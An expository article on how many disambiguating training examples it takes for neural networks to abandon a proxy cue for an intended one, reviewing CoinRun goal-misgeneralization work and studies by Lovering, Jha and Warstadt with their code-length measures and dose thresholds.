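# How many disambiguating training examples it takes to move a neural network off a proxy cue

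## What a disambiguating example is and how a dose is measured

The examples used to train a neural network nearly always fit more than one rule. When two features of the input both predict the right answer throughout training, the data don't determine which one the network should use. Networks often learn the feature their designers didn't intend, and the mistake stays hidden until the network receives examples for which the two features predict different answers. One remedy is to add some of these examples to the training data. Researchers have measured how many are needed in language models, game-playing agents and image classifiers, and the number ranges from none to more than the experimenters supplied.

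One small example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced as a test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles in between kill on contact. Only the coin brings a reward. An agent that does well on such levels could have learned to get the coin or to run to the right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) mentions a third possibility, heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. All of these rules earn the full reward in training. If the coin is in the middle of the level instead, an agent that runs to the right can run past it without collecting it, and the agent in the 2021 paper generally did.

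Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, reduce the problem to one question. If f(3) is 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 8 if the rule is doubling, 7 if the rule is adding three, and 6 if f always gives 6. The single training example fits all three rules equally well, so a learner's answer depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favor some rules over others.

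### The four combinations of two cues

The *intended cue* is the feature or goal that the designer wants the network to use, such as the coin in CoinRun. The *proxy cue*, such as the right-hand end of the level, gives the same answer as the intended cue on most or all of the training data. When their answers differ, the intended cue is correct and the proxy is wrong. An *ambiguous example* is a training example on which both cues give the same answer. A *disambiguating example* is one on which they give different answers and the label or reward follows the intended cue.

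Two yes-or-no cues can combine in only four ways. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to classify sentences by, for instance, whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with the presence of the word "the" as the proxy. The sentences below are shorter than theirs but follow the same pattern.

| | Proxy present (contains "the") | Proxy absent (no "the") |
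|---|---|---|
| **Intended cue present** (main verb in "-ing") | "Cats who eat the mice are purring." Label: yes. Ambiguous. | "Cats who eat mice are purring." Label: yes. Disambiguating. |
| **Intended cue absent** | "Cats who are eating the mice purr." Label: no. Disambiguating. | "Cats who are eating mice purr." Label: no. Ambiguous. |

Warstadt and colleagues used both kinds of disambiguating example, those with only the proxy and those with only the intended cue. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, added only the first kind, reasoning that real language datasets look like that. Such examples show that the proxy is not enough for a "yes", but they are still compatible with the rule "say yes when both cues are present". Only an example with the intended cue and without the proxy rules that out. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments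 with number sequences, some networks did well when the intended cue appeared with the proxy but failed when it appeared alone.

Game levels have no labels, so a disambiguating level has to be defined by reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *distinguishing* if some best way of pursuing the proxy goal earns less than the maximum intended reward, and non-distinguishing otherwise. Randomizing the position of a coin does not always produce a distinguishing level, because the coin may land where the agent has to pass anyway. The share of randomized levels therefore somewhat overstates the share of disambiguating ones.

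### From a series of doses to a threshold

Most of the experiments have the same design. The experimenter builds a training set of ambiguous examples, makes a fixed portion of it disambiguating, trains a network, and tests it on examples in which the cues disagree. The test has to use disagreeing examples because a network that follows the proxy gets every ambiguous one right. The disambiguating portion is the *dose*, and the experimenter repeats the run from the same starting network with different doses. Warstadt and colleagues tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent, and Lovering and colleagues tried 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent.

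The measurement also needs a control, because a network that fails the test may prefer the proxy or may be unable to detect the intended cue. Warstadt and colleagues therefore first trained each model on every cue alone and dropped the combinations of model and cue that did badly. Langosco and colleagues addressed the same problem in CoinRun by counting agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that ran capably to the wrong place.

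The outcome is a curve showing how the network's reliance on each cue changes with the dose. A handful of disagreeing examples among thousands barely changes the average training error of a network that follows the proxy, and a large network can memorize them as exceptions. At a dose of one half, the proxy predicts the label poorly and there are too many exceptions to ignore. In between, a network may follow the intended cue on some test examples and the proxy on others, and runs that differ only in their random starting point may give different results. Warstadt and colleagues score a network's behavior from −1, where it always follows the proxy, to 1, where it always follows the intended cue.

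The *threshold dose* is the lowest tested dose at which the trained network follows the intended cue by a stated criterion. Lovering and colleagues set the criterion at an F-score above 0.99, where the F-score is a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every answer is right. Suppose a network scores 0.60 with no disambiguating examples, 0.70 at a dose of 1 percent, 0.93 at 5 percent and 0.995 at 10 percent. Its threshold dose is 10 percent by their criterion, but it would be 5 percent with a criterion of 0.9. A dose between 5 and 10 percent might also have met their criterion, but none was tested.

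Coarse steps make this worse at low doses, where many of the interesting changes happen. In the series of Lovering and colleagues, a measured threshold of 1 percent could mean a true value anywhere between 0.1 and 1 percent, a tenfold range. At either end of a series, the experiment gives only a bound on the threshold. Some networks follow the intended cue at a dose of zero, so their threshold cannot go lower however strong their preference is. Others have not fully switched even at the highest dose. The models that Warstadt and colleagues pretrained on just one million words had not done so at 1 percent, the highest dose in that series, so we know only that their threshold is above 1 percent. It would be a mistake to record it as "about 1 percent" or to leave such cases out of an average.

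In games, the criterion also has to account for accidental collection, since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible and counting how often the agent still collected it. An agent has to exceed that rate before collecting the coin is evidence that it is pursuing the coin.

### Share, count and cost

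The amount of disambiguating data can mean its share of the training set, the number of examples, or how heavily each disagreement penalizes a learner that sticks to the proxy. The same share can be a different number of examples in different studies. A dose of 0.1 percent was ten sentences for Warstadt and colleagues, but 200 examples in the number-sequence experiments of Lovering and colleagues, which had 200,000 training examples.

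The reward an agent loses by following a proxy is easiest to see in games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues separate this loss from the share of distinguishing levels, α, in their formal model. In each of those levels, an agent following the proxy can lose more than an amount of reward C. If missing the goal loses an agent a tenth of the available reward in 10 percent of levels, its average loss is 1 percent. Its average loss is the same if it forfeits all the reward in 1 percent of levels, even though that dose is a tenth as large.

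They also prove a result about small doses. Suppose rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, and training may stop once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with that policy. Whether it does depends on the network's inductive biases, which they deliberately leave out of their model.

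Some experiments change more than one of these at once. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a version of CoinRun where the experimenters widened the stretch of the level in which the coin could appear, instead of randomizing a share of the levels. A wider stretch produces more disagreement between the cues and also puts the coin farther from the end. The dose is a percentage of the level's length, which is easy to mistake for a share of the training data.

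### Description length and prequential code length

Several of the experiments also measure how hard each cue is to learn. They use *description length*, the number of bits needed to state a rule together with the labels it fails to predict. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains it with a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs. Only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them to the receiver. Without any rule, each yes-or-no label takes one bit. If they share a model that gives the correct label a probability p, the label takes −log₂ p bits. That is about 0.01 bits if the model gave the right label a 99 percent probability, and 6.6 bits if it gave the wrong label a 99 percent probability. Summed over the data, this is the same loss that classifiers minimize in ordinary training.

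The receiver also needs the model, but sending a network's weights is impractical. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a million weights at 32 bits each take 200 times as many bits as the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images. *Prequential code length* is the number of bits needed to send the labels by a method that avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on the network's design, starting state and training procedure. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a model. Both then train identical networks on that block and use them to encode and decode the next one. They repeat this, training each time on everything sent so far, until all the labels have been sent.

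Here is an invented case with 160 yes-or-no labels in five blocks. One set of labels follows a cue the network learns quickly, and the other follows a cue it learns slowly.

| Block | Labels in block | Easy cue: bits per label | Easy cue: bits | Hard cue: bits per label | Hard cue: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no model yet) | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
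| 3 | 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **160** | | **21.8** | | **66.0** |

By the last block the network predicts both sets of labels well, so final accuracy would hardly distinguish the cues. The code lengths differ threefold because the hard cue took longer to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a real case of this when they trained classifiers on the internal representations of a language model. In the model's lowest layer, their classifier scored 93.7 percent on real parts of speech and 96.3 percent on tags assigned to words at random. Judged by accuracy, the random tags seemed better represented, but they took 302,000 bits to encode, against 173,000 for the real ones.

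Lovering and colleagues use code length in this way to measure *extractability*, how easily a classifier learns to read a feature off a network's representations. They compute the code length for each cue on a separate dataset and divide the proxy's by the intended cue's. A ratio below 1 means the intended cue is harder to extract than the proxy. If the easy cue in the table were the proxy and the hard one the intended cue, the ratio would be 0.33.

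Code length depends on the learner, so the same labels may have a short code with a pretrained network and a very long one with an untrained network. It also depends on the training procedure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) updates its model after every ten examples, while Voita and Titov train on portions that roughly double in size. Code lengths from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. The code can also be longer than sending the labels without a model. Lovering and colleagues found this when their networks overfitted the small early blocks and then assigned high probability to wrong labels in the next block.

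### The question about complexity

A dose may reflect how complicated the intended cue is, and description length suggests why. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the length of a rule, which is fixed, to the length of the data encoded using that rule, which grows with the number of examples. A complicated intended cue gives the shorter total once it shortens the encoded data by more than its own extra length. On this account, a more complicated intended cue needs more disambiguating data, and Lovering and colleagues state much the same hypothesis in terms of extractability.

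But the same calculation shows that the dose does not measure complexity alone. Suppose ten of 1,000 examples contradict the proxy, and a learner follows the proxy with whatever confidence minimizes its loss. The contradictions add about 81 bits to its total log loss. With 10,000 examples and the same 1 percent share, they add about 808 bits. If the dataset grows to 10,000 but the number of contradictions stays at ten, they add about 114 bits. The cues are the same in all three cases, but a 1 percent share adds ten times as many bits in the larger dataset.

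The dose also depends on both cues. A network may need no disambiguating examples to learn the intended cue over one proxy, but many to learn the same cue over another. At best, then, the dose could measure how complex the intended cue is relative to the proxy, for a given learner and amount of data. Testing whether a larger dose means greater relative complexity requires experiments that grade each cue separately and then check whether the grades predict the dose.

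## Pairs of text features graded by how easily they are extracted

Lovering and colleagues ran the kind of experiment this test requires. For each of 24 pairs of cues, they measured the code length of each cue on its own and, separately, how much disambiguating data a network needed before it followed the intended cue. They expected the threshold dose to be higher when the ratio of the proxy's code length to the intended cue's was lower. Three of the four researchers had tried a simpler version a year earlier, using only sequences of numbers.

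### Sequences of numbers

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, trained small LSTMs to sort sequences of ten numbers into two classes. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2. The intended cue was one of four: the sequence contains a 1, starts with the same number twice, has the same number twice in a row anywhere, or starts and ends with the same number. The test sequences drew on different numbers from the training sequences, so a network couldn't succeed by memorizing which pairs of numbers meant "yes".

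Each training set started with 200,000 ambiguous sequences, half with both cues and half with neither. Jha and colleagues then added between 0 and 100,000 disambiguating sequences of each kind, in ten steps, and trained 1,191 networks on the combinations. The results differed greatly among the four intended cues. When the intended cue was the presence of a 1, the networks followed it even with one proxy-only sequence for every 10,000 that had both cues. When it was an adjacent duplicate, one proxy-only sequence for every sequence with both cues was not enough. The networks stopped relying on the 2 but mostly didn't start relying on duplicates, except in some runs whose training data also had many duplicates without a 2.

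Adding a few disambiguating sequences can change a network's accuracy without teaching it the intended cue. Suppose a network has learned to answer "yes" when there is a 2 and "no" otherwise, and the experimenter adds a few sequences that have the intended cue but no 2 and are labeled "yes". The network can fit them by answering "yes" more often whenever the 2 is missing, which makes it more accurate on the new kind of sequence and less accurate on sequences with neither cue. Jha and colleagues saw this pattern up to about 2,000 added sequences, or 1 percent of the training data. Beyond that, accuracy rose on all four kinds of sequence together, which no rule based on the 2 alone could produce. Adding proxy-only sequences produced a similar but noisier pattern.

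An experimenter who tested only on the kind of example just added to the training set would therefore record progress even if the network had swapped one bad rule for another. This is a good reason to use a criterion that also covers ambiguous test examples, as the F-score in the 2021 paper does. Jha and colleagues could not tell whether the turning point depended on the number of added sequences (2,000) or their proportion (1 percent), because every series started from the same 200,000 sequences.

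For the 2021 paper, Lovering and colleagues kept the task but used a simpler way to vary the number of proxy-only sequences. They replaced up to half of the 200,000 sequences with proxy-only ones instead of adding more. The table gives the code lengths from both papers in kilobits (thousands of bits). The examples have five numbers instead of ten, and the ratios for the three duplicate cues are calculated from the code lengths in the two columns before them.

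| Intended cue | Example | Its code length, 2020 | Its code length, 2021 | Proxy's code length, 2021 | Ratio of proxy to intended, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| Starts with a duplicate | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80 | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.0024 |
| Adjacent duplicate anywhere | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250 | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.0015 |
| First number equals last | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120 | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.0009 |

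Detecting a 1 is about as easy as detecting a 2, and the network reached zero error on every kind of test sequence at a dose of 0.1 percent. When the intended cue was that the first number equals the last, the network failed to adopt it even when proxy-only sequences made up a large part of the training data. This difference is in the predicted direction. But three of the four ratios are below 0.0025 and the fourth is above 1, so the experiment compares one easy cue with three very hard ones and cannot show how the threshold changes in between.

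Two of the four cues had code lengths above the 200 kilobits that the labels would need without a model, because of the overfitting already mentioned. The 398-kilobit code length has little to do with the length of the written rule, since "the first number equals the last" takes one short line in any programming language.

The 2020 and 2021 papers, which have three authors in common, also rank the adjacent-duplicate and first-equals-last cues in opposite orders of complexity. In the 2020 paper, the adjacent duplicate had the longest code, about twice that of the first-equals-last cue, and it also went with the worst accuracy. In the 2021 paper, the first-equals-last cue had the longest code by a wide margin. The networks differed only slightly, for instance in the function applied in the hidden layer, and the papers computed the codes on differently composed data.

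### Twenty pairs in English sentences

The larger experiment used English sentences and pretrained language models. The task was to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the intended cue was always a rule of grammar:

- A verb agrees in number with its subject ("the girls are playing", but not "the girls is playing").
- Words such as "ever" need a suitable context, such as a negation ("no girl ever played", but not "a girl ever played").
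- A verb like "recognize" can go without its object only if a word like "what" stands in for it ("I know what you recognized", but not "I know that you recognized").

Linguists call the last of these a filler-gap dependency. Lovering and colleagues paired each rule with several proxies that occurred with the grammatical sentences in training. In one set, for example, every grammatical sentence started with a word from a short list, such as "often". Other proxies were the sentence's length, its tense, or whether its nouns were singular. Some of the grammars also had a harder version with more nested phrases. There were seven pairs for agreement, four for "ever" and similar words, and nine for filler-gap sentences. One of the nine had no added proxy, and its disambiguating sentences broke a further restriction on where gaps may occur.

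One of the agreement pairs illustrates the procedure. The proxy is that the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it, which in many English sentences is the subject. When a phrase containing another noun comes between the subject and the verb, the nearest noun is no longer the subject. The sentences below follow the pattern of the paper's grammar.

| Sentence | Verb agrees with subject | Verb agrees with nearest noun | Label | Kind |
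|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher of the lawyer greets the guard. | Yes | Yes | Acceptable | Ambiguous |
| The teacher of the lawyer greet the guard. | No | No | Unacceptable | Ambiguous |
| The teachers of the lawyer greets the guard. | No | Yes | Unacceptable | Disambiguating |
| The teachers of the lawyer greet the guard. | Yes | No | Acceptable | Disambiguating, but not used |

The dose here is the share of sentences of the third kind. Lovering and colleagues left sentences of the fourth kind out of both the training set and the test set, so a network that required both kinds of agreement would also have passed the test.

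To get the proxy's code length, they trained a copy of the network to tell the third kind of sentence from the second. The subject disagrees with the verb in both kinds, so only the nearest noun distinguishes them. For the intended cue's code length, they trained a copy to tell the first kind from the third. The verb agrees with the nearest noun in both of these, so only the subject distinguishes them.

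BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, needed 113 bits for agreement with the subject and 305 bits for agreement with the nearest noun, a ratio of 2.7. BERT therefore learned the grammatical rule more quickly than the proxy. When the proxy is instead a list of opening words, BERT learns the proxy more quickly than the agreement rule. The next table gives the ratios for the simpler agreement grammar, calculated from the published code lengths.

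| Proxy | BERT: intended cue, bits | BERT: proxy, bits | BERT: ratio | T5: ratio | GPT-2: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with nearest noun | 113 | 305 | 2.70 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Noun before the verb is singular | 93 | 77 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.46 |
| Starts with a listed word | 150 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The ratio falls down each column, by more than thirtyfold for BERT and GPT-2, even though the grammatical rule stays the same. It also differs across models for the same pair of cues, dropping from well above 1 to below 1 along the first row. If the hypothesis is right, GPT-2 should need more disambiguating sentences than BERT to learn subject agreement instead of nearest-noun agreement, and both should need many more when the proxy is an opening word. When the intended cue was easier to extract than the proxy, the models generally solved the task without any disambiguating sentences.

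### Measuring the threshold

Each training set had 2,000 sentences. If the disambiguating sentences replaced ambiguous ones, as in the number sequences, the doses were 0, 2, 20, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 sentences. Lovering and colleagues trained each model three times on every combination of pair and dose, with different random seeds. They tested four pretrained models released in 2018 or 2019 (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5) and an LSTM without such pretraining, which started from GloVe, a set of word representations from 2014.

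They applied a strict criterion, an F-score above 0.99, to a test set of 3,000 sentences: 1,000 with both cues, 1,000 with neither, and 1,000 with only the proxy. With the usual F-score for the "acceptable" class, a network that followed the proxy would wrongly accept all 1,000 proxy-only sentences and score 0.67. A network that made no other mistakes could wrongly accept at most 20 of them and still pass.

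The threshold dose tended to be lower for pairs with a higher ratio of code lengths. Lovering and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pairs by one measure with their order by another. It is −1 when the orders are exactly opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the GloVe network and −0.50 for GPT-2. A correlation of −0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the ranks unaccounted for. The correlations also describe only order, so they can't be used to convert a ratio of, say, 0.1 into a number of sentences.

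To check whether the result depended on using code length, Lovering and colleagues replaced it with the area under a network's loss curve while it learned each cue, which also measures how slowly the network learns. The correlation strengthened to −0.81 for T5, weakened to −0.64 for BERT and disappeared for the GloVe network. The pattern still holds for the four pretrained models, but how the models rank by how well the ratio predicts depends on the measure.

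### Which of the two cues does the predicting

The correlations above come from an early version of the paper that used all 20 pairs. During review, the researchers found that the pretrained models could not reliably learn two of the proxies even when nothing competed with them. These were almost certainly the singular-noun proxies in the filler-gap sentences, since BERT needed more than 3,000 bits for each of those and no more than 319 for any other proxy. A network cannot rely on a proxy it cannot detect, so these pairs have a very high ratio and presumably need little disambiguating data. They therefore strengthen the correlation without testing the idea much.

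In the final version, the researchers kept only the pairs for which a model reached at least 90 percent accuracy on each cue in isolation. The next table gives the correlations with the threshold dose before and after that change. The correlation should be positive for the intended cue, meaning that a longer code goes with a higher threshold, and negative for the proxy and the ratio.

| Model | Intended cue alone: early | Intended cue alone: final | Proxy alone: early | Proxy alone: final | Ratio: early | Ratio: final |
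|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | 0.68 | −0.71 | −0.63 | −0.82 | −0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.73 | −0.69 | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| T5 | 0.48 | 0.81 | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.55 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.45 | −0.24 | −0.50 | −0.29 |
| GloVe network | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.58 | −0.48 |

The ratio still predicts the threshold well for BERT and RoBERTa and moderately for T5. For GPT-2 the correlation is now weak and not statistically significant. The GloVe network learned only 11 of the 20 pairs, and most of those needed a dose of 50 percent, so there is almost no variation in the threshold to predict.

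The single-cue columns are more relevant to the question of complexity. For RoBERTa, the proxy's code length predicts the threshold almost as well as the ratio does, while the intended cue's code length doesn't predict it at all. For T5, the intended cue's code length alone has a correlation of 0.81 with the threshold in the final version, stronger than the ratio's, and the proxy's code length has no predictive value. Only BERT fits the hypothesis, with both cues predicting the threshold and the ratio predicting it better than either.

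Much of this probably comes from how the pairs varied. Excluding the two faulty proxies, BERT's code lengths range from 12 to 319 bits for the proxies, a 27-fold difference, but only from 93 to 443 bits for the intended cues, so the proxy largely determines the order of the ratios. For T5 the two ranges are about equal, with the longest code roughly three and a half times the shortest. Where the correlation for the intended cue is weak, the three grammatical rules may have been too similar in difficulty for that model. Pairing one fixed proxy with intended cues of widely different difficulty would test the intended cue's effect more directly. The number sequences have that design, but they include only four cues, and their ratios fall at two extremes.

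In most cases, the difference between the two code lengths correlated slightly more strongly with the threshold than their ratio did. In the final version, the correlation for the difference was −0.81 for BERT and −0.65 for T5. This fits the compression account of Marty and colleagues, which compares rules by a difference in bits rather than a ratio. But the improvement is small, and 18 or 20 pairs are too few to show which form is right.

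In the final version, Lovering and colleagues also replaced the threshold in their main results with the F-score averaged over all doses, which they considered easier to understand. The ratio's correlation with this average is 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2, 0.57 for T5 and 0.14 for the GloVe network. For GPT-2, the same ratio had a correlation of only −0.29 with the threshold. One likely reason for the difference is that the threshold can take only seven values and discards most of the curve. A model that climbs quickly to an F-score of 0.98 and stays there gets the same threshold as one that improves only at the last dose. The whole curve is therefore a safer basis for measuring a cue than the dose at which the F-score crosses 0.99.

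### Limits of the code lengths

Lovering and colleagues would have preferred to measure the intended cue from sentences that contain it without the proxy, but for two of the three rules they could not construct such sentences properly. A grammatical sentence with "ever" needs a negation or some other licensing word, so it always contains something a network could memorize instead. A grammatical filler-gap sentence must contain both the gap and the word that fills it. The researchers therefore used the indirect comparison described above, between sentences with both cues and sentences with only the proxy.

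They checked the indirect method on the number sequences, where both methods are possible, and it put the four cues in the same order as the direct method. The values were close for three of the cues, but for the first-equals-last cue the direct method gave 607 kilobits and the indirect method gave 398, which is the figure in the main table.

In the language experiments, the indirect estimate seems to partly reflect the proxy as well. BERT needed 223 bits for the filler-gap rule when the proxy was a list of words, and 443 bits for the same rule in the same simple grammar when the proxy was sentence length. The sentences in the second set were all long, which may have made the gap harder to find. Whatever the reason, the code length depends on the dataset as well as the rule. The near doubling is large given that BERT's code lengths for the intended cues span less than a fivefold range.

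The indirect estimate is also close to the outcome it is supposed to predict. To pass the final test, a network must accept sentences with both cues and reject those with only the proxy, and the code length measures how quickly it learns that same distinction when about half the examples illustrate it. Lovering and colleagues let all of the network's weights change during this measurement, as in the main experiment, whereas many other studies of what a language model represents keep the model fixed and train only a small classifier on top of it. The results therefore show that a network that learns a distinction quickly from plentiful examples will usually also need few examples to adopt it over the proxy. This is useful to know, but less surprising than a link between the number of examples needed and an independent measure of the rule's complexity would be.

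The 20 pairs share three grammatical rules and a handful of proxies, so a peculiarity of one rule can affect as many as nine pairs. A significance test that treats the pairs as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

T5 needed more disambiguating data than the other pretrained models, but Lovering and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. T5 was pretrained to answer in text. They had trouble training it to do this task that way, so they added a linear classifier and trained it to output one of two classes. T5 may have needed more data because of this change, rather than because of what it had learned about grammar. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa and GPT-2 is fairer because all three used the same kind of classifier.

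They also make no causal claim. Something else, such as how often a construction appears in the pretraining text, could both make a feature easy to extract and lower the threshold. To help separate these possibilities, they suggest training a model on an intermediate task such as parsing, which should make grammatical features easier to extract, and checking whether it then needs fewer disambiguating examples.

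If the link is causal, a proxy that is far easier to extract than the intended cue can keep a network from using that cue, even when the same network learns it easily in isolation. A moderate amount of extra data may not change this. Both papers therefore suggest that better representations could help where added examples do not. Warstadt and colleagues, working at the same time, studied one way to get better representations, pretraining on more text.

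Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, take up the broader idea that training a classifier to recover a feature measures a network's inductive bias. They describe this as a response to criticism of the usual aim of measuring how much linguistic information a representation contains, which had led to paradoxical results. Their work supports this reading of code lengths but does not repeat the dose experiment.

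All five models in the 2021 paper are small and old by current standards, and all were fine-tuned to output a class label. The paper's correlations cannot be carried over to recent models that learn a task from instructions or by reinforcement learning, although a later experiment applies the same design to reinforcement learning.

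## Grammatical against surface cues as pretraining grows

Lovering and colleagues used existing pretrained models and varied the pair of cues. Warstadt and colleagues instead kept a fixed set of cue pairs and varied the amount of pretraining text. The number of disambiguating examples needed to move the model off the surface cue fell as pretraining grew, so it depends on more than the two cues.

### Twenty pairs of cues

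Their tasks are called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). The set pairs each of four grammatical features, the intended cues, with each of five surface features, the proxies.

The grammatical features are a main verb ending in "-ing", an adjective, an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept", and a control construction. "Sue is eager to sleep" has a control construction because "eager" describes Sue, unlike "Sue is likely to sleep", where "likely" describes the sleeping. For the surface features, a network only has to check whether the sentence starts with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", appears in title case (Like This), or is longer than a set number of words.

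Many of the sentences are odd because a program generated them from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. These come from the task that pairs "-ing" main verbs with the word "the".

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ambiguous | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training, ambiguous | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
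| Training, disambiguating | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | Yes | No |
| Training, disambiguating | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | No | Yes |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

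The label always depends on the main verb. Every sentence contains an "-ing" verb, so a network has to work out which verb is the main one rather than just look for those three letters.

The main verb is the first verb in the training sentences above, but the last verb in the test sentences. A network that checks the first verb would get both test sentences wrong, and so would one that looks for "the". To tell these two networks apart, Warstadt and colleagues also made ambiguous sentences with the same structure as the test sentences, which a network that relies on "the" gets right and one that checks the first verb gets wrong. For features that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, they also used different words in training and testing.

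### The linguistic bias score

The score that Warstadt and colleagues use, from −1 (always the proxy) to 1 (always the intended cue), is the *linguistic bias score*. It is the Matthews correlation between a network's answers and the correct labels on the disambiguating test sentences:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A score of 0.7 corresponds to 85 percent accuracy when the errors are evenly split, as when a test has 500 sentences of each kind and a network gets 425 of each right.

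A score near 0 is harder to interpret than one near −1 or 1. The network may follow the grammar on half the sentences and the proxy on the other half. Or it may have learned to answer "yes" only when both cues are present, and so answer "no" to every test sentence. The formula then divides by zero, and the score is usually set to 0.

### Thirteen models and 3,471 runs

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained their own versions of RoBERTa, Facebook's variant of BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from English Wikipedia and self-published books. They tried 25 configurations at each of the three smaller amounts and 10 at the largest, and kept three models per amount, for a total of 12. The thirteenth model was Facebook's own RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

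They fine-tuned each model on nine control tasks, one per feature, and on the 20 ambiguous tasks at four doses. They used three learning rates for each combination, which makes 267 runs per model and 3,471 in total.

The models at the two ends of this range differ from the others in more than the amount of pretraining text. The 1-million-word models have 45 million parameters, while all the others have 125 million, and the 1-million-word models are also very poor language models. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would make prediction as hard, is above 130, compared with less than 12 for the 10-million-word models. At the other end, RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web text. There is only one such model, so its results cannot show how much models pretrained on that same text would differ from one another.

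In the control tasks, which test each feature alone, most models came close to a perfect score on most features. The exceptions were the models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which did poorly on adjectives and control constructions. When a model scored below 0.7 on a control task at some learning rate, Warstadt and colleagues discarded its results at that learning rate for every task using that feature. The results for the smallest models therefore come mostly from the other two grammatical features, and models with different amounts of pretraining are not compared on exactly the same tasks.

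### The dose at which preference flips

With no disambiguating examples, every model except RoBERTa-base mostly followed the surface cue. RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical cue more consistently but still used the surface cue much of the time. The next table gives the range of doses in which the grammatical rule began to overtake the surface rule. The counts assume 10,000 training sentences.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of training set | Number of sentences |
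|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Not complete at 1% | More than 100 |
| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already under way at 0 | 0 |

The ranges are too wide to show how quickly the number of disambiguating examples needed falls as pretraining grows. With a hundredfold increase in pretraining text, from 10 million to 1 billion words, that number could have fallen by almost a factor of ten or hardly at all. The 10-million- and 100-million-word models have the same range, so we can't tell whether they differ.

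Warstadt and colleagues found these doses by plotting the distribution of scores over all the tasks and looking for the dose at which grammatical scores began to predominate. So they are not strict thresholds either, as some tasks switch to the grammatical cue at a lower dose and others at a higher one.

They point out that the first very successful pretrained language models, such as BERT, were trained on between 1 and 30 billion words, the range in which RoBERTa begins to follow grammatical cues unprompted. They suggest that earlier pretrained models may have been of little use because they were trained on too few words. That is possible, but they tested nothing between 1 and 30 billion words, so the match is loose.

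### Title case and sentence length

One task, which pairs irregular past-tense verbs with title case, shows the effect of more pretraining. A network that follows the verb cue should output "yes" for "The cats slept" and "no" for "The Cats Meow". RoBERTa-base did this reliably after ten disambiguating sentences, or 0.1 percent of the training set. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 sentences, or 1 percent. The 1-million-word models eventually stopped relying on title case but never learned the verb rule, much like the number-sequence networks that stopped relying on the 2 without learning to detect duplicates.

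For this pair, 0.3 percent disambiguating examples was not enough for the models pretrained on 1 billion words, but 0.1 percent was enough for RoBERTa-base, so the share needed fell by more than a factor of three. This is firmer evidence than the averages because the cues are the same for both models.

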